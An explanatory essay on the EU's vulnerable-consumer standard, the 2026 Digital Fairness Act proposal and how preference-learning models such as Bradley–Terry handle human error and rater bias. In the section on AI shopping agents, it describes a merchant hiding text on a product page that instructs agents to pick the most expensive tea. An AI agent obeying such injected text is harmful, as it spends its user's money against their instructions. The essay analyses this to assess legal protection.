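The article's list assumes that traits such as age identify the people who choose badly. *Consumer vulnerability across key markets in the European Union*, a study commissioned by the European Commission, allows a partial check of that assumption. It used a literature review, interviews, a consumer survey in Norway, Iceland and all 28 member states of the time, and experiments in five countries. It covered energy, finance and the online environment.

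The study defined vulnerability much more broadly than Article 5(3). As the European Commission's *Understanding consumer vulnerability in the EU's key markets* (2016) summarises it, consumers can be vulnerable because of their social characteristics, their behaviour, their situation or the market itself. They are vulnerable if any of these puts them at higher risk of bad outcomes, limits their ability to maximise their well-being, makes it hard for them to obtain or absorb information, leaves them less able to buy or choose suitable products, or makes them more susceptible to certain marketing practices.

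By this definition, more than four fifths of consumers showed signs of vulnerability in at least one respect, and a third did in several. More than half said they did not compare offers in the financial and energy sectors. In the experiments, 37 per cent failed to choose the best deal when the offers were complex.

Some of these signs are weak evidence of a person's ability to choose. The European Commission's *Energy Consumer Trends 2010* (2015) reported early results for Denmark, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania and the United Kingdom, where 49 per cent of about 5,000 respondents did not compare electricity deals at all. In Lithuania the figure was 83 per cent, but many people there had only one supplier in their area. They may have been badly off as customers, but they had nothing to compare. The broad definition suits a government that wants to improve the energy market, but a court needs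 to know whether a particular sales practice changed what people decided.

#### The electricity experiment

The electricity experiment is closer to the court's question. Participants first chose between two tariffs with complex prices. The tariff they picked became their current contract, and they then chose whether to keep it or switch to one of two new offers. Of the participants, 1,259 also saw two aids from British regulation, a standardised rate for comparing tariffs and a personalised projection of each tariff's cost. The other 1,263 saw neither.

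In the first round the aids made no real difference, with 78 per cent of people choosing the best tariff without them and 79 per cent with them. In the second round only 22 per cent found the best offer without the aids, compared with 37 per cent with them. The improvement was largest, at 23 percentage points, in the United Kingdom, where people already knew the aids. It was also clear in Denmark, Portugal and Lithuania, but in Romania it was too small to be statistically reliable.

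If exactly one of the three offers was best, someone choosing at random would have picked it a third of the time. The participants did so only 22 per cent of the time, so carelessness alone can't explain their choices. Something must have drawn them towards the worse offers, perhaps a reluctance to give up their current contract or a price structure that made an expensive tariff look cheap. Errors like these are systematic biases, and they affected a general group of consumers who weren't selected for age or infirmity.

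#### Whether age predicted poor choices

Age predicted some difficulties but not others. Consumers over 75 were less likely than those aged 35 to 44 to report trouble obtaining or understanding information about energy. They were more likely to have access-related problems comparing and switching, and they chose the best tariff less often in the experiment. *Commission publishes study aimed at combatting consumer vulnerability* (European Commission, 2016) reported that, across the sectors, people over 55 generally had more problems comparing deals and switching than middle-aged people, but were less likely to be excluded from markets.

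The results for education were also mixed. Less educated consumers reported fewer problems comparing energy deals than highly educated ones, but made worse choices in the experiment. The European Commission suggests that they may have been overconfident or relied on rules of thumb. When a survey asks people whether they find choosing difficult, those who choose worst may therefore be the least likely to notice that they have a problem. People who were good at arithmetic made better choices but were less likely to compare deals in real life.

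In the energy sector, the strongest and most consistent predictors concerned the market and people's dealings with it. For instance, consumers who had been unable to read contract terms because of small print reported more problems comparing and switching. The European Commission classifies this as a feature of the market, but it also depends partly on the person, since poor eyesight and impatience both make small print harder to read. The finding still counts against a rule that looks only at who the consumer is, because suppliers can change the size of their print but not the age of their customers.

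Duivenvoorde had already discussed four surveys by consumer authorities. In the British, American and Canadian surveys, older people were victims of unfair practices less often than other age groups, and the Dutch survey found no relationship with age. These results are puzzling because laboratory research shows that older people tend to process information more slowly and have more trouble ignoring irrelevant details. Many are also socially isolated, so they may have nobody to ask for advice and may welcome a salesman's company.

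Older victims may be less willing to admit they were deceived, as the British report suggested without evidence. Older people may also compensate for a reduced ability to analyse offers by taking more time, making notes or drawing on experience. They have little chance to do this in an experiment with unfamiliar tariffs, whereas surveys about real life reflect its benefits. The results of the energy experiment and the surveys can therefore both be correct, because old age can make a complicated offer harder to analyse without making a person easier to deceive overall.

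### Stereotypes and the average pensioner

The surveys found that people with low incomes, little education or a lower social class were only slightly more likely to be victims. Differences between men and women depended on the practice. In the British survey, more women fell victim to miracle health cures and more men to risky investments. Duivenvoorde concludes from such evidence that vulnerability is hard to capture with general categories and that one should avoid labelling whole groups as vulnerable.

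Labelling a group as vulnerable can itself harm its members. A law that treats everyone over 65 as easily deceived repeats a stereotype that the surveys do not support, and it may encourage companies to refuse older customers a product or ask them for extra proof that they understand it. It is much safer to assume that six-year-olds are easily deceived, but Duivenvoorde warns against treating all minors alike, because teenagers can often process information about as well as adults but have less experience and weaker impulse control.

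The European Parliament made a related complaint in a 2012 resolution. According to Parltrack's summary, *Strategy for strengthening the rights of vulnerable consumers*, Parliament said that the usual concept treats vulnerability as internal to the person and puts very different people in one permanent category. It wanted the concept to include people made vulnerable by their situation. For example, a healthy forty-year-old arranging a funeral the day after his wife's death may agree to almost any terms, but may bargain hard over a car a year later. The Commission's proposal of November 2026 would redraft the exception to take account of personal circumstances.

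Duivenvoorde also asks why the cause of a consumer's vulnerability should matter. Social isolation makes people easier to persuade whether it comes from old age or from moving to a foreign city, and so do limited mental abilities, whether they come from youth or from poor schooling. If the law protects one person and not the other, there must be a reason other than their ability to resist the practice. One reason is administrative convenience, because age is easier to prove than loneliness, but this is rather weak when the trader knew that his customer was lonely.

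People within each group also differ greatly. Duivenvoorde notes that "elderly consumers" include both a 65-year-old and someone over 90. The average member of the group is therefore a fiction with the same defect as the average consumer. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people over 65 misunderstand the telephone company's letter because of memory problems and the other 80 recognise it as an offer. The average person over 65 is not misled, so the 20 remain unprotected even if the court accepts that older people are a vulnerable group.

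A court can solve this by defining the group more narrowly, as older people with memory problems. This definition is closer to the cause of the mistake, but the group is harder for a trader to recognise, since he rarely knows who has memory problems. If the court narrows the group until it contains only people who would misunderstand the letter, the average member is misled by definition and the test becomes circular. The result can therefore depend as much on how the court defines the group as on how people react.

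Duivenvoorde would rather have courts ask whether the trader in a given case exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, and treat membership of a group as helpful evidence. This test would work well for the repeated prize letters, where the company writes to people because they answered before. It would be harder to apply to the telephone company if the company had sent one badly designed letter to the whole country and never thought about dementia. The word "exploits" suggests a trader who acts knowingly, while the UCPD also covers careless traders. Every successful advertisement takes advantage of some human tendency, so judges would still need a standard for how much resistance to expect from buyers.

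### Vulnerability built into websites

Online traders can often learn more about a customer than a shop assistant could. In *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) acknowledge that personalised marketing benefits consumers in several ways but warn that it may also create new vulnerabilities. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) go further in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, describing digital vulnerability as "a universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility" to power imbalances that they attribute to automated selling, the data sellers hold about consumers and the design of online markets.

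They call this vulnerability architectural, relational and data-driven. It is architectural because the website that carries a sales message also determines which options the user sees, in what order, and how much effort it takes to reach them. It is relational because it arises between a particular user and a seller who knows and controls more than the user does. Data connect the two, since the seller can use what it learns about users to change the website. One co-author explained in a later presentation that a seller can use machine learning to discover people's hidden biases, insecurities and fears. According to Micklitz's *Digital and Financial Vulnerability in Payment Services* (2023), this can make people vulnerable even if they belong to none of the law's vulnerable groups.

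A seller can exploit a bias without having a psychological theory. An online lender might show half its visitors a page with an insurance box already ticked and the other half a page with an empty box, then keep whichever page sells more policies. This is called A/B testing. If the lender repeats it with hundreds of small changes, it may end up with a page that exploits a bias nobody at the company could name. The lender can also run the tests separately for visitors who arrive late at night or have just had a loan application rejected.

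The conditions of Article 5(3) would fit such a lender poorly. The people its page influences may share neither an age nor an infirmity, and the group may exist only as a pattern in the lender's data. The targeted-group rule is more promising, because a lender that shows a special page to recently rejected applicants has chosen its group. If the lender designs a page for one person, the logic of the rule would make that person the benchmark. But the UCPD refers to a "particular group of consumers", so a court may hesitate to extend the rule to an individual.

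The lender's tests would also provide unusually good evidence. The lender randomly divided its visitors and recorded how the ticked box affected sales, which is the kind of comparison an authority needs to establish that a practice changes decisions. The tests would show how many people bought insurance because of the box, but they would not show by themselves whether those people wanted it. The authority might also be unable to obtain the records.

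BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, likewise described a "universal state of susceptibility" in a 2023 paper quoted by the legal blog Transformative Private Law. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) more cautiously finds that vulnerability online may increasingly affect "most, if not all, consumers".

However, if the exception covers everyone, no general standard remains. Duivenvoorde raised this objection to a broad reading of Article 5(3) nine years before Helberger and colleagues published their article. Almost any advertisement to the general public will confuse somebody, so if each confused minority counted as a vulnerable group, the exception would apply to almost every advertisement and advertisers would have to make every message "idiot proof". That would bring back the German law of the hasty buyer and make advertising in the mass media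 practically impossible.

The objection is strong against a broad reading of the article but only partly answers Helberger and colleagues. Duivenvoorde was concerned about messages that a few people misunderstand on their own, but the lender adjusted its page until it misled ordinary users. Traders could comply with a rule against such pages by not selecting designs for their power to mislead, so they would not have to anticipate every possible misunderstanding.

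If nearly everyone is vulnerable to a web page, so is the average consumer, and a court can prohibit the page under the ordinary test. Since *Compass Banca*, courts can take account of biases that affect reasonably careful people. The argument that nearly everyone is vulnerable online is therefore more useful for describing the average consumer than for extending Article 5(3), because that provision's reference to "only" an identifiable group makes little sense when applied to the whole population.

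The definition does not give enough support to the factual claim that vulnerability is universal. The 2016 study found signs of vulnerability in more than four fifths of consumers, but it counted signs such as not comparing electricity tariffs, which may have nothing to do with websites. The tariff experiment is better evidence that a complicated choice can mislead people of all kinds, since every type of participant benefited from the aids. But it did not involve a seller who adapts its offers to each user.

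Even if all consumers were vulnerable, some would be more vulnerable than others. A pre-ticked box may catch a distracted lawyer once and a man with dementia every month, and only the lawyer is likely to notice the charge and cancel. If the law called both vulnerable, it would need another term to give the man with dementia more protection. The OECD avoids this problem by proposing some measures for all consumers and others for specific groups.

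## The Digital Fairness Act proposal: vulnerability from personal circumstances

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would repeal the UCPD and carry over its substance. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, consider the name a misnomer because it understates the regulation's scope. The rules would also apply in ordinary shops. The proposal would keep the average consumer as the general standard but widen the exception for vulnerable groups and ban some online practices outright.

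The proposal builds on a review of existing laws, or "Fitness Check", that the Commission published in October 2024. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the review covered the UCPD and the directives on consumer rights and unfair contract terms between 2017 and 2023. The Commission concluded that all three directives were still necessary and that their general principles had given businesses enough legal certainty in a varied digital market. It also found gaps and attributed some of the remaining uncertainty to differing national interpretations.

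The Commission had considered changing the definition of the average consumer and, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, asked for views on whether it should better reflect how people behave online. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for an update. According to Conventus Law, the Dutch consumer authority suggested writing into the law that consumers have limited time and "cognitive bandwidth" and often rely on mental shortcuts.

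Such a sentence would be true of nearly everyone but would not help a judge decide whether a particular web page distorts people's decisions. Courts can already take cognitive biases into account since *Compass Banca*. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the general test still refers to the average consumer whom the practice reaches or addresses, or to the average member of a targeted group.

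### The new wording of the exception

The changes to the vulnerable-group rule are larger. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the new list of vulnerabilities, and Legal 500 paraphrases the other conditions.

| Element | Article 5(3) of the UCPD | Article 5(3) of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | "only" a clearly identifiable group | "primarily" particularly vulnerable consumers |
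| Source of the vulnerability | "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" | "disability, age, credulity", or a grave misfortune or circumstance |
| Trader's foresight | The trader could reasonably foresee the effect on the group | The trader could reasonably foresee the vulnerability |
| Benchmark | Average member of the group | Average member of the group |

If "primarily" accurately reflects the legal text, it removes the worst problem with "only". Suppose 1,000 people mistake the telephone company's letter for a notice, and 600 of them are older people with memory problems. The exception would apply under the new wording, but not on a strict reading of the UCPD, because the letter also misled 400 others.

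If the numbers were reversed, the letter would mislead 400 older people with memory problems and 600 others who opened their post in a hurry. The trader might still escape, because most of the victims would not belong to the vulnerable group. A court could avoid this result by comparing rates instead of totals. If the letter misled half of the people with memory problems but only one in fifty of everyone else, the court could reasonably say that it primarily affected the first group, even though more of the victims were in the second.

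Accounts of the new source of vulnerability differ. Legal 500 refers to "personal circumstances", but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the wording as "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The second version is much narrower. Moving to a foreign city is a personal circumstance that may leave someone isolated and easier to persuade, but it rarely impairs their judgment. A man arranging a funeral the day after his wife's death would probably qualify under either version. Borrowers who need money the same afternoon are a harder case, because they can fully understand an offer and still fear the delay that refusing it might cause.

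The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the quoted words come from the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices. There, they describe a trader who knowingly exploits a customer's misfortune. The new exception would require only that the trader could have foreseen the vulnerability, so the same words would also cover careless traders.

The change would matter less for an undertaker than for a bank that sends all its customers a confusing letter about their accounts. The undertaker directs his price list at bereaved people, so the targeted-group rule already makes the average bereaved customer the benchmark. The bank can foresee that some of its customers have recently been widowed, so under the new exception a court could judge the letter by how the average recently widowed person would read it.

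A related ban in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The list of vulnerabilities omits credulity, but it includes people's economic situation without requiring that it impair their judgment.

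The AI Act protects individuals as well as groups. This would help someone who sees a web page that software has adapted to him alone, since a court would not have to find a group to which he belongs. But the Act requires significant harm, whereas a trader can break the UCPD by distorting a trivial purchase. A lender that used AI to press ruinous loans on people in debt might break both laws, but one that used it to trick them into buying a €5 policy would probably break only the UCPD. Goodwin (2025) adds that the AI Act covers few consumer products, and that chatbots and customer service assistants face minimal obligations under it unless they are explicitly manipulative.

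### Prices for people the trader knows to be vulnerable

Article 13 of the proposal covers personalised prices based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as how much they would pay. A trader who knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable may not set such prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm. A student discount would normally remain lawful because it does no harm.

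This rule applies whether or not the trader has distorted a decision. A customer can make a fully informed choice to pay an inflated price that is clearly displayed. The average-consumer test is poorly suited to such a case because the customer is complaining that he paid more than other people, not that he misunderstood the offer.

Article 13 also requires the trader to know that the individual to whom he offers the price is vulnerable. That is very different from foreseeing that a group will include vulnerable people. The telephone company, for example, can foresee that its letter will reach people with dementia without knowing who they are.

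Suppose a game shop's software correctly estimates that each of 1,000 customers has a 70 per cent chance of being under eighteen, and the shop charges all of them more. The shop can be practically certain that it is overcharging hundreds of minors. But any one customer has a 30 per cent chance of being an adult, and a court might not call that reasonable certainty. If the shop only had to foresee that the group would include minors, it would clearly meet the condition.

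An online shop might have no estimate of its customers' ages. Software that tries out prices and keeps the most profitable ones may end up charging more to people who browse at three in the morning, without anyone at the company finding out why they pay. Some of these customers may be ill or unable to control their spending. A court would have to decide whether the company knows what it could have discovered from its own data.

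Under the proposal, traders do not have to process additional personal data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that this makes the ban narrower than the headlines suggest. It also rewards traders who avoid finding out. But a shop that had to identify every vulnerable customer would need information about people's health, debts and family lives. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, had warned that rules built on broad notions of vulnerability could conflict with data minimisation, the EU privacy law principle that organisations should collect only the personal data they need.

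The proposal is narrower still for personalised advertising. Article 12 prohibits advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 does not contain one. An advertiser who targets recently divorced people may therefore be subject only to the general rules.

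### Bans that need no average consumer

Courts would still need the average-consumer benchmark to apply the general clause and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, but not for the blacklist, which would grow to 52 practices according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). A new part of the list would cover "dark patterns", website designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that an authority would not have to show that a listed pattern is likely to influence anyone.

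For example, a trader could no longer use a pre-ticked box to infer that a customer agrees to pay for an additional product, whether or not the box would change the average consumer's decision. This saves time and gives traders a clearer rule, but some of the new bans still require judgment. These would stop traders from using misleading or ambiguous language when they present a choice, giving important contractual information too little prominence, or creating the false impression that there is no alternative to the featured option. A judge can see whether a box is ticked, but needs some idea of who is reading a sentence to decide whether it is ambiguous. The judge may well fall back on the average consumer, even without having to consider whether the ambiguity affected a purchase.

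Article 10 also contains a general ban on websites and apps whose design is likely to deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort their buying decisions. It covers designs that are not on the list, and applying it again requires predicting how people will react. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes wording that refers to "consumers" without the word "average", so a court could consider a substantial minority of users. But the UCPD's definition of material distortion also refers simply to "consumers", and courts have read it together with the average-consumer test, so they may do the same with Article 10.

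A breach of the new digital duties would likewise be unfair in itself. For example, when a free trial ends, the trader would have to remind customers and get their express agreement before charging them. A court would only have to check whether the trader did this, not whether the average consumer would have remembered to cancel. The legislature has in effect already decided that people forget, and the rule would apply even to a customer who would have remembered.

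The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions research on consumer behaviour and enforcement experience among the reasons to do this. Under *Compass Banca*, a national court has to establish that a bias is strong enough to distort decisions in the particular case. With a blacklist, the Commission would assess the evidence once, for all traders. Blacklisting would suit a design that reliably misleads people everywhere, but courts would be better placed to judge a design whose effect depends on the product.

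Evidence may become easier to obtain for practices that still need proof. Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that a court or authority could order a trader to disclose how an online practice works and how it affects consumer behaviour. For example, an authority could ask an online lender for the results of the tests it used to choose between versions of its pages. This would give traders a reason to keep fewer such records, though online sellers can hardly improve their pages without running tests.

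The Commission could also investigate a large company itself if the company's practice harms consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, together containing two thirds of the EU's population. According to National Law Review, national authorities would then lose their power to pursue the same trader on the same facts. This could reduce the differences between countries that Hinrichs and De Hert expected after *Compass Banca*. But the Court recognised in the "lifting" cream case that the average consumer varies with language and culture, so the Commission might find that the same slogan misleads people in some countries and not in others.

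### When software does the shopping

The average-consumer test assumes that a person looks at an offer and decides. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the proposal's rules for software that can conclude contracts for its user without human intervention, such as a program that reorders washing powder. Under Article 26, a trader who provides such an agent must ask the consumer on first use whether he wants to confirm every contract, some contracts (such as those above a certain price), or none. The consumer can change this setting at any time, and he keeps his consumer rights even if he lets the agent buy on its own. Financial services are exempt.

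A stricter rule applies to conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has some other interest in it, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. William Fry sees this as a duty of loyalty and notes that, oddly, a retailer's own assistant might never be able to buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking.

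An AI agent told to buy tea made with real raspberries will probably check the ingredients on Teekanne's box every time and ignore the golden seal. In this respect it is closer than most people to the attentive buyer in the Court's early food cases. But a merchant can mislead it in ways that would not work on a human, for example by hiding text on the product page that instructs agents to choose the most expensive tea.

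The general test works badly here because the average consumer would not see the hidden instruction and so could not be misled by it. William Fry points out that the ban on dark patterns concerns interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers and does not mention merchants who manipulate the agent. Whether the general rules apply depends on whether the agent's decision counts as the consumer's transactional decision.

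A court could treat the purchase as the consumer's own and consider whether it would have happened without the hidden instruction. This would keep the causal part of the test without relying on an assumption about human attention. It fits William Fry's view that the proposal assumes an agent acting on a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer.

The court might still set a standard of care for agents, since a merchant can't anticipate every error by badly made software. It could imagine a reasonably capable agent, much as it now imagines a reasonably circumspect buyer. But human buyers differ, so a misleading label usually deceives only some of them. If millions of people use the same agent, a trick that works once may affect all of them, and may stop working after an update. The court would have to judge the merchant by what agents could do at the time of the purchase, as *CaixaBank*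 requires for what borrowers knew.

If the consumer confirms each purchase, his attention matters again, but he reads the agent's summary instead of the merchant's page. The average-consumer test suits the summary quite well, because the agent's provider is also a trader and can mislead him by leaving something out. It is harder to decide how much attention a court may expect of him. Someone who confirms thirty small purchases a week will probably stop reading the details, but the protection against conflicts of interest relies on his reading them.

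### Reactions and the next steps

Critics raised a similar objection to the rules on addictive design. Providers of products that foreseeably encourage compulsive use would have to let users turn off features such as autoplay. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Belgian Social Democrat MEP Kathleen Van Brempt, who said an "off" switch hidden in the settings places all the responsibility on the user. Her group wants such features to stay off until users explicitly agree to them. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the Commission's choice a "historic mistake". Liesbet Sommen, a Belgian Christian Democrat, praised the Commission's courage but asked why the safer settings proposed for children could not also apply to adults.

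Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, likewise welcomed much of the proposal but objected that it leaves too much of the work to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. The objection is strong if many users who want to stop scrolling never open the settings. Switching the features off by default would protect those users and slightly inconvenience people who like autoplay, but it would not help users who agree to every request on the screen.

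The DSA Observatory (2026), an academic project, had suggested amending the general clause to state that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. This would have directed courts' attention to the trader's conduct as well as the buyer's abilities, which is close to what Duivenvoorde had recommended. According to Legal 500's summary, however, the proposal's definition of professional diligence is essentially the one in the UCPD.

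Technology companies had opposed new legislation from the start. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addressed the harms. The Fitness Check gives them some support, since the Commission found the old principles sound. But the Commission also found legal uncertainty, and a general principle does little for consumers if authorities need years of litigation to apply it to each new design. CCIA, a technology industry association, accepted that vulnerable consumers need special attention in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), published a month before the proposal.

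The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before the proposal becomes law. The Council had welcomed the plan for an act against personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, but warned against undue bureaucracy. In late November 2026 there was no timetable, and Jones Day expected that adoption could take a long time. The new rules would apply twelve months after the regulation enters into force. Until then, courts will continue to apply the UCPD.

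## How preference learners model human error

A preference learner needs a rule that connects what people want with what they choose. The simplest rule, that people always choose the option they like best, cannot account for even one mistake. If a shopper who prefers tea buys tea nine times and coffee once, the rule can fit all ten purchases only by treating her as indifferent between the two. Designers therefore usually allow for random mistakes.

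### The Boltzmann choice model

The Boltzmann choice model is the usual formula for choices that include such mistakes. The probability that someone chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

U(a) is the utility of option a, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum includes every option on offer, including a. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

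Suppose a borrower's utility is 1 for a loan without insurance and 0 for the same loan with insurance. If β is 0, each option has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so she chooses the better one 50 per cent of the time. If β is 1, the weights are 2.72 and 1, and she chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If β is 3, the weights are 20.1 and 1, and she chooses it 95 per cent of the time.

In this model, the borrower makes large mistakes less often than small ones. At β = 1, the borrower takes an option that is worse by 1 about 27 per cent of the time, but one that is worse by 5 less than 1 per cent of the time. This is plausible for many decisions, because people confuse two similar loans more easily than they sign a ruinous one by accident. But only the size of the loss affects how often a mistake happens, so the small print and the clerk's manner make no difference unless they change the utilities.

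### From choice theory to chatbots

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. If a traveller takes the car twice as often as the bus, she should still do so after a railway opens. Each option then has a fixed weight, and people choose options in proportion to their weights. Writing the weight as exp(βU) gives the Boltzmann choice model.

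Luce's rule works badly when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a borrower is equally likely to take a loan with or without insurance. If the lender now offers the same policy in either a red folder or a blue one, the rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third. Her predicted chance of buying insurance rises from a half to two thirds, though the folder's colour should hardly affect her choice.

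In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula by assuming that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but that the researcher can't observe all of that utility. If the unobserved parts vary independently between options and follow a particular bell-like distribution, people will choose each option exactly as often as the Boltzmann model predicts. Under these assumptions, an apparent mistake may be a sensible choice made for a reason the researcher doesn't know.

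Computer scientists use the model in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from a series of actions, such as a driver's route. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how early methods looked for goals under which the observed behaviour was clearly better than the alternatives. Most researchers then switched to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It treats each whole route as one option and assumes the driver takes it with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Entropy measures unpredictability, and the method assumes the driver is as unpredictable as the observed pattern allows.

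Chatbot developers mostly use a simpler case, in which a rater picks the better of two answers. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each answer a score and makes the probability of preferring a to b depend on the difference:

P(a over b) = exp(U(a)) / (exp(U(a)) + exp(U(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the two names interchangeably. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding 5 to every score would leave the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

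*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) calls Bradley–Terry the dominant approach. It underlies both reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Raters judge under time pressure and particular instructions, and may reward a confident answer even if it is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the standard formula has no term for these influences.

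### What β leaves open

The formula contains β and U only as a product, so observing choices isn't enough to estimate them separately. The table shows how often someone takes the better of two options.

| β | Utility gap of 1 | Utility gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

Two borrowers may both refuse the insurance 88 per cent of the time. One chooses fairly reliably (β = 2) but doesn't care much (a gap of 1), while the other chooses less reliably (β = 1) but cares twice as much (a gap of 2). Watching them make the same choice more times would confirm the 88 per cent but wouldn't show which borrower is which.

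The ambiguity is harmless if the learner only ranks options for one person. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a Boltzmann learner with a wrong β still ranks everything correctly, provided the rest of the model is right. The ambiguity matters when designers compare or add up different people's utilities. If they set β to 1 for everyone, the model treats carelessness as a lack of interest. A tired or confused person's wishes then count for less than those of someone who cares just as much but chooses more consistently.

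### When a bias looks like a preference

With any β above zero, the model predicts that people choose the worse of two options less than half the time. Suppose that none of 100 borrowers wants the insurance, but the lender's presentation leads 70 to sign. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 will infer that the insurance is better than no insurance by 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30. Assuming that borrowers are less reliable makes the error larger. With β = 0.1 the inferred advantage is 8.5, because under the model a careless person who still signs 70 per cent of the time must want the policy very much.

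In the electricity experiment in the European Commission's 2016 study, people without help apparently chose worse in the second round than they would have at random. The Boltzmann model doesn't allow for this, so a learner that used it would infer that most of these people did not want the best deal.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same thing can happen with the people who rate chatbots. Similar working conditions can push raters' judgments in the same direction on certain kinds of question. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the raters' condition raises the share who prefer the first from 50 to 53 per cent. A reward model that fits the shifted figure exactly scores the first answer 0.12 higher. The error is small, but developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, which can make the bias more visible in what it writes.

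Reward models can also amplify a bias in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied single features of answers, such as length and jargon, and compared the models' preferences with people's. The models preferred structured answers 89.5 per cent of the time and wordy ones 60.1 per cent. Across all the features, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. The raters' bias can't be the whole explanation, since the models went against what most people preferred. The paper traces part of the problem to the training data, where such features can distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

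*Patterning in Practice* (2026) tries to correct this by changing the weight of each comparison. The researchers estimate how giving a pair of answers more weight would affect a reward model's errors on a benchmark, calculate weights that should make the model rely less on surface cues, and retrain it. Because those cues did predict which answer raters preferred in the original data, someone has to decide that they are a bias and not part of what makes an answer good.

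### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, without further assumptions, a learner can't work out people's biases from the same choices it uses to infer their wishes. They model a person as a reward function, which measures how good each action is for the person in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, confusion and bias. The learner has to infer both parts from behaviour alone.

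Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, for any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, so more data would not help. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour.

A borrower who signs for the insurance can therefore fit any of these descriptions:

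| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | She behaves as she does regardless of what she wants |
| Exactly what she does, including signing | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The opposite of what she does | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The loan, but not the insurance | She chooses sensibly but misunderstood the joint offer |
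| To avoid the loan and get the insurance | She plans as in the row above, but against her own wishes |

Most people who knew how the lender had presented the policy would consider the fourth row the most reasonable. The first three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate splits, and the fifth reverses the fourth. All five predict that she would sign. A helpful system that adopted the second would sell her more insurance, and one that adopted the fifth would try to keep her from getting the loan. Building on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the system does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

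#### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

If a split fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward function produces that behaviour, so a few more lines of code turn a program for the split into a program for the behaviour. The behaviour therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest such split. A few lines of code can also turn a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate splits, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The degenerate splits are therefore about as simple as any split that fits the behaviour.

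A reasonable split of behaviour into preferences and errors probably needs a longer program, because it has to state which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Anchoring, the bias that Purnhagen and van Herpen tested on coffee packs, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description would have to include such differences. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, so behaviour alone does not determine which actions are mistakes.

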